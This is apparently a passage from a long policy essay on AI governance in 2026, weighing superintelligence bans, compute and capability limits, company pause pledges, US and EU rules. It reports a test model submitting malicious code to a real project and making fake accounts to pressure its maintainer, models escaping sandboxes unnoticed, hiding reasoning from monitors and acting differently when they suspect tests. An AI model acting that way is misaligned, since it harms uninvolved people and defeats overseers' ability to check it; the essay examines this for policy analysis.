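The two positions are compatible if the ban is narrow enough. A state could forbid machines with aims of their own while permitting AI that designs drugs, just as the Biological Weapons Convention permits vaccine research. But nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has interests. Denying a dangerous system legal status also would not remove the danger, whereas an immigration officer can turn a person away at the border. The rule would therefore have to cover building and running such machines, using criteria that inspectors can observe, such as whether a system resists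 shutdown or acts outside its permissions. It would also have to apply to the AGI that the state supplies to every citizen as a public utility, since the state would need to be sure that this AGI is not self-willed.

Hughes still finds broader halts much less appealing. The Nation reports that in late March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centres. Under the heading "Is a Data Center Moratorium Technoprogressive?", Hughes's May newsletter recommended an essay that favoured democratising AI over fighting data centres and proposed turning the campaign towards green energy. This is consistent with his older view, since a data-centre moratorium would stop hospital software as well as superintelligence.

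### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Others want an explicit ban. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions able to manage it. After the summer's break-outs, Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). According to MINT Lab, the journalist Garrison Lovely wanted the United States to ban training runs larger than those behind the escaped models and to seek an agreement with China that both sides could verify.

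The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes the most detailed mechanism. In Chapter 8 of the online book *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates what governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they must manage, the powerful general AI that already exists. A prohibition needs precise definitions and has to be international, because a company can move away from a local one. Managing existing AI can be less precise and handled more at the national level.

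Aguirre's main tool is hardware. Software crosses borders easily, but the most capable AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and easy to count. Chips can also have security features like those in mobile phones. Aguirre described chips that reveal their location, connect only to others on an approved list, or run only while licensed. A regulator would license a small amount of computing at a time, and could switch a system off by declining to renew. Hughes had endorsed nearly the same idea for DNA synthesisers in 2007. Hughes's regulation and Aguirre's prohibition therefore differ little technically, and the two disagree mostly about where to set the limit.

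Hughes's old objections are weaker here than they were. In 2007 he expected AI research to be hard to inspect because it needed no special building, but training the largest models now takes data centres that satellites can see. However, if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much after three years, so a fixed limit would soon permit what it was meant to forbid. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, and eventually the hardware might be small enough to hide. A ban of this kind can delay what it forbids for years, possibly many, but probably not for ever.

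It also creates a new centre of power, because whoever can switch off the world's AI chips could use that power against opponents. The same objection applies to a state monopoly. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone's licence lapses would help prevent abuse, but it would slow the response to an emergency.

### Transhumanists in a hurry

A long prohibition is hardest to accept for people who expect AI to save their lives. Kurzweil has predicted that around 2030, AI-assisted medicine will begin to add at least a year to well-informed patients' remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Someone aged 80 who believes this may see a 20-year ban as a death sentence. Maréchal describes a commercial version of this hope, in which superintelligence will solve all of humanity's problems, so building it quickly is both a moral imperative and "the investment opportunity of a lifetime".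 Investors have a financial interest in this belief, which is a reason to check it carefully but does not make it false.

Extending the simple calculation for a one-year delay to Miotti's 20-year ban gives 1.1 billion preventable deaths, at 55 million a year. If only people now alive count, the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 14 percentage points to be worthwhile. Supporters of a ban generally think the danger is greater than that, and many also count future generations, which makes the required reduction much smaller.

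The calculation assumes that only superintelligence can end ageing. If ordinary research, with AI tools built for biology, could do it ten years into the ban, the number of lives lost to the ban would fall by half and the threshold would fall to about 7 points. Nobody knows whether it could. But this is the assumption that technoprogressives are best placed to change, because they already want governments to pay for research on ageing. London Futurists' programme for the London conference included a talk by the longevity campaigner Didier Coeurnelle on "defeating aging" and "safeguarding AGI" as two challenges to handle together. A government that prohibited superintelligence could exempt AI systems limited to biology, subject to checks against weapons work, and spend much more on trials of drugs that slow ageing. Each therapy from those trials would reduce the number of lives lost in a further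 year of delay.

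## Whether AI governance in 2026 meets the condition

No country has prohibited superintelligence. The companies trying to build it work under their own safety policies, some voluntary agreements and a few laws. Someone who thinks societies should control the dangers of a technology as they develop it can ask five questions about these arrangements:

1. Does anyone identify the danger before a developer builds the system, or at least before its release?
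2. What evidence of safety does the developer have to provide?
3. Who can refuse?
4. What happens when something goes wrong?
5. Who gets the benefits and carries the risks, and did those people have a say?

This list is a reconstruction that neither Treder nor Hughes wrote, and other technoprogressives might choose different questions or judge the answers differently. The questions about danger and evidence come from Treder's rule of going as fast as is safe. Those about refusal and sharing come from Carrico's definition, and the one about failure comes from Collingridge's advice to make mistakes easy to correct. The standard is fairly lenient because it requires only that safety work keep pace with development.

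### Tests before release

Leading developers check their models for danger against capability thresholds, which are abilities that a company names in advance as too dangerous without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or nuclear weapons. To find out how close a model is to such a threshold, testers can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

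Small trials of this kind are hard to interpret. If 5 of 100 novices succeed alone and 10 of 100 succeed with the model, the model may have doubled their chances. But a gap that large would appear by luck nearly one time in five even if the model made no difference.

Thresholds partly avoid the Collingridge dilemma, because a company has to decide beforehand what it will do if an ability appears, but does not have to predict when that will happen. However, the tests need a working model, so they usually identify a danger after the company has built the system. They also find only the abilities that somebody thought to look for.

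Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In July 2026 one of its tests went wrong. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. The safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world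 harm resulted.

The institute responded well. It published a report in early August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing. But the incident also shows that safeguards can come too late if the first ones apply only at release. The maintainer had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and a rule about releasing models to the public would not have protected them.

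### Monitoring is becoming harder

No set of tests covers everything a model might do later, so developers also monitor models at work. A second AI often reviews the model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures.

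| What AISI measured | Recent models | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written reasoning, by the time a strong student would need | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | At most about 6 minutes |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without setting off an alarm | 45 per cent (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32 per cent (a newer, unnamed model) | Under 15 per cent |

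A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The 45 per cent figure comes from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, where the monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. The testers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The figure also excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of runs. Monitors caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

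Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases. In Anthropic's own audit, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

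The missing estimate could matter a great deal, because the same low test score is compatible with very different rates of misbehaviour outside tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate outside tests is also about 1 per cent. If the model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all the bad runs fall within the other 4 per cent, and the rate in those runs is 25 per cent. If it misbehaves only because it thinks nothing in the test is real, the true rate could also be close to zero.

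Safety work can keep up only if people's ability to check AI systems grows roughly as fast as the systems' abilities. Results from AISI, one of the few public bodies with early access to the models, suggest that people's ability to check them is shrinking in some respects. This is the most direct evidence that current arrangements fail the condition.

### What companies have promised

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it withdrew the commitment to pause alone. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often gave ambiguous results and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements without wider cooperation. It now publishes risk reports and separates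 what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because there was a race, and it may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But such a promise is most useful in a race, since a company with no serious rivals is under less pressure to hurry. Anthropic's argument supports a rule that binds every developer more than it supports having no rule.

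OpenAI, its main competitor, did stop for a while. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as saying OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models that month, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

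This is close to what Treder's rule requires, since the evidence was bad and the model did not go on sale. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. If its managers had decided to release the model anyway, no clear public rule would have stopped them.

On 29 September six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police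 yourselves." Independent audits would be a real improvement if the auditors could publish the problems they found, but for now a company that ignores the commitments risks little more than embarrassment.

### Proposed limits on capability

In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. No other head of a leading AI company has come as close to making the control of risk a condition of progress.

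A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity to measure the limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the prediction is as hard as choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

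Unlike a fixed limit on computing power, a limit on loss would reflect at least some of the improvement in training methods. But it would miss other progress, such as gains from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to reward a model for good answers and successful actions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

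Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to cheat, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

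Past models support Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously over those almost three years. Mowshowitz also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of this kind can slow development, but regulators cannot use it to predict whether the next model will be able to design a virus.

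Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers, but they are harder to obtain, and a model that recognises a test might distort some results. The Rupture Brief notes that each company measures loss on its own private code, so scores cannot be compared between companies. It also reports that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators working inside the laboratories.

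Outside evaluators would improve the evidence, but under Carrico's definition the decision to refuse belongs to accountable public authorities. An agreement among a few companies could still be useful while governments prepare a law, especially if the companies published the limits and the results.

### Government power in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The law firm MoFo's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order. Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory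 licence.

Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The left-leaning think tank argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, and says experts across the political spectrum agree.

The episode shows that the American government can refuse, and that it can act within days. That is more than most technoprogressives would have expected from an administration so friendly to the industry, and it weakens the claim that nobody can stop a powerful company.

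It does not make the refusal accountable. The testing framework did not exist when the government acted in June, so Anthropic could not have known the framework's standard for its models. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished and that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. The law professor Heath (2026) had warned in June, in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, that the order rested on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A president could use this power to keep a dangerous model from the public or to punish a company that had criticised the government, and voters would struggle to tell which had happened.

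Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treated the directive as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly asks for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". A published threshold, written reasons and a right of appeal would do much to meet these needs. The government could still withhold details that would help an attacker.

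Conner also asked whether the framework would stop companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it did, AISI could lose its early access to American models, which is one of the best sources of evidence about the risks the framework is meant to control.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the most complete law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and different parts apply from different dates:

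- Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data.
- Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.
- Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into line.

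The EU has also moved to postpone its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act comes closer to the technoprogressive idea of regulation than any other arrangement now in force, because elected governments and a parliament passed it and courts can review the Commission's actions.

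The weakest point is timing, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer that uses a powerful system only inside its own laboratories may therefore avoid many of the Act's duties, even though the system could still escape or help to build a more dangerous one. AISI's incident happened during this kind of work.

Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated quickly. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Taken literally, the law's definition may miss some of the world's most advanced models within a year of taking effect. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate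 models on other grounds, so the European rules should stay current for longer.

### No international inspectors

Hughes wanted international agencies to inspect laboratories, but no treaty yet authorises such inspections for AI. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but it assesses evidence and cannot enter a data centre. When AISI tests an American model, one country's government is in effect checking another country's technology. This is a useful beginning, but AISI depends on the company's cooperation and cannot block a release.

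The technical obstacles may be smaller than the political ones. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Chemical weapons inspections show that countries sometimes accept such checks on a technology they want to keep. But those inspections took decades to negotiate, and chemical weapons did not offer any country a lasting military and economic lead. Still, Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international deal to slow AI down.

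### Consent and control

Most Americans seem to want slower development. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

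These polls are good evidence that the public has not agreed to the present pace, but they do not show what it would accept instead. One person who says "too fast" may want a month of extra testing, while another may want a permanent ban. Answering a poll also requires no sacrifice, whereas a real limit might mean waiting longer for a medicine or paying more for a service. A legislature is a better place to settle such trade-offs.

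Control over the models is highly concentrated. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, values Anthropic and OpenAI at well over a trillion dollars each. Parekh adds that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free. The benefits are therefore spreading much faster than HIV drugs did in the 1990s. But free users have no say in which system the company builds next, and the company can change the price.

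The risks are spread even more widely, and with less consent. Users can close their accounts, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted could not opt out, and nobody could opt out of the risk from a virus released with an AI's help. People outside the United States, China and Europe have hardly any formal say. The June directive halted foreign use of two leading models, and if a hospital in Kenya had depended on them, its Kenyan staff could not have voted against the officials responsible.

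The table applies the five questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | When does it look for danger? | What evidence? | Who can refuse? | What follows a failure? | What say does the public have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing | Before and after release | The institute's own tests | The company | A public report and changes to testing | Indirect, through the British government |
| Company policies | Mostly before release | Tests and standards the company chooses | The company | The company may withhold the model | None |
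| White House Accord | Left largely to the companies | Internal and independent audits | The company | No legal penalty so far | Indirect, through the president |
| American framework and export controls | Up to 30 days before release | Unpublished | The federal government | Possible withdrawal | Indirect, but voters cannot see the standard |
| EU AI Act | Mainly when a model goes on the market | Tests and risk assessments | The European Commission | Incident reports, fines or withdrawal | Elected lawmakers passed it |
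| OpenAI's proposed limits | Before the next level of capability | Progress in monitoring | The companies | Not specified | None proposed |

No single arrangement in the table has a reasonable answer to every question, although each question is answered by at least one of them. The institute with some of the best public evidence cannot refuse a model, while the government that has used its power to withdraw models has not published its standard. The proposal for the earliest intervention is not yet in force. A technoprogressive would have to conclude that the condition is only partly met, and that the shortfall is largest for systems still in the laboratory.

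### Whether the shortfall justifies slowing down

Defenders of the present pace often reply that rivals would not stop, and in cyber tasks those rivals are close behind. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at these tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the leading American companies stopped for a year and nobody else did, they could lose their lead in cyber tasks.

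Shorter pauses seem to set a company back much less. Two months after OpenAI halted work on its top models, its best model and Anthropic's had the same score on Parekh's scoreboard. One case does not prove that pauses do little harm to a company, and some of the harm may appear later. But the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that any company that hesitates will never catch up. Fear of rivals is also a reason to want common rules and inspections.

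Another objection is that delay leads to deaths, because AI may help to cure diseases. By a simple calculation that counts only people now alive, a month's delay to every life-saving benefit is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. A 30-day government test would usually lead to far fewer deaths than such a delay, because research can continue during the test and most new models do not contain a cure ready for patients. The objection is much stronger against a halt of many years, particularly one that also covered AI built for medicine.

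The reply that safety research needs advanced models has the best evidence. AISI could not have discovered how well Mythos 5.2 evades monitors without access to the model, and Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest once a dangerous system existed. A ban that began too early would prevent some of this learning. OpenAI's September pause had the same drawback because it stopped evaluation as well as training, but pausing evaluation made sense after several models had misbehaved during tests that summer.

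But researchers can study a model without the company selling it, and they do not need a stronger one every few weeks. Mythos 5.2 already gives them an urgent problem to work on. If a company says it must build advanced systems to make them safe, a regulator could reasonably ask it to finish testing each one, show the results to outsiders, and fix what they find before it trains the next.
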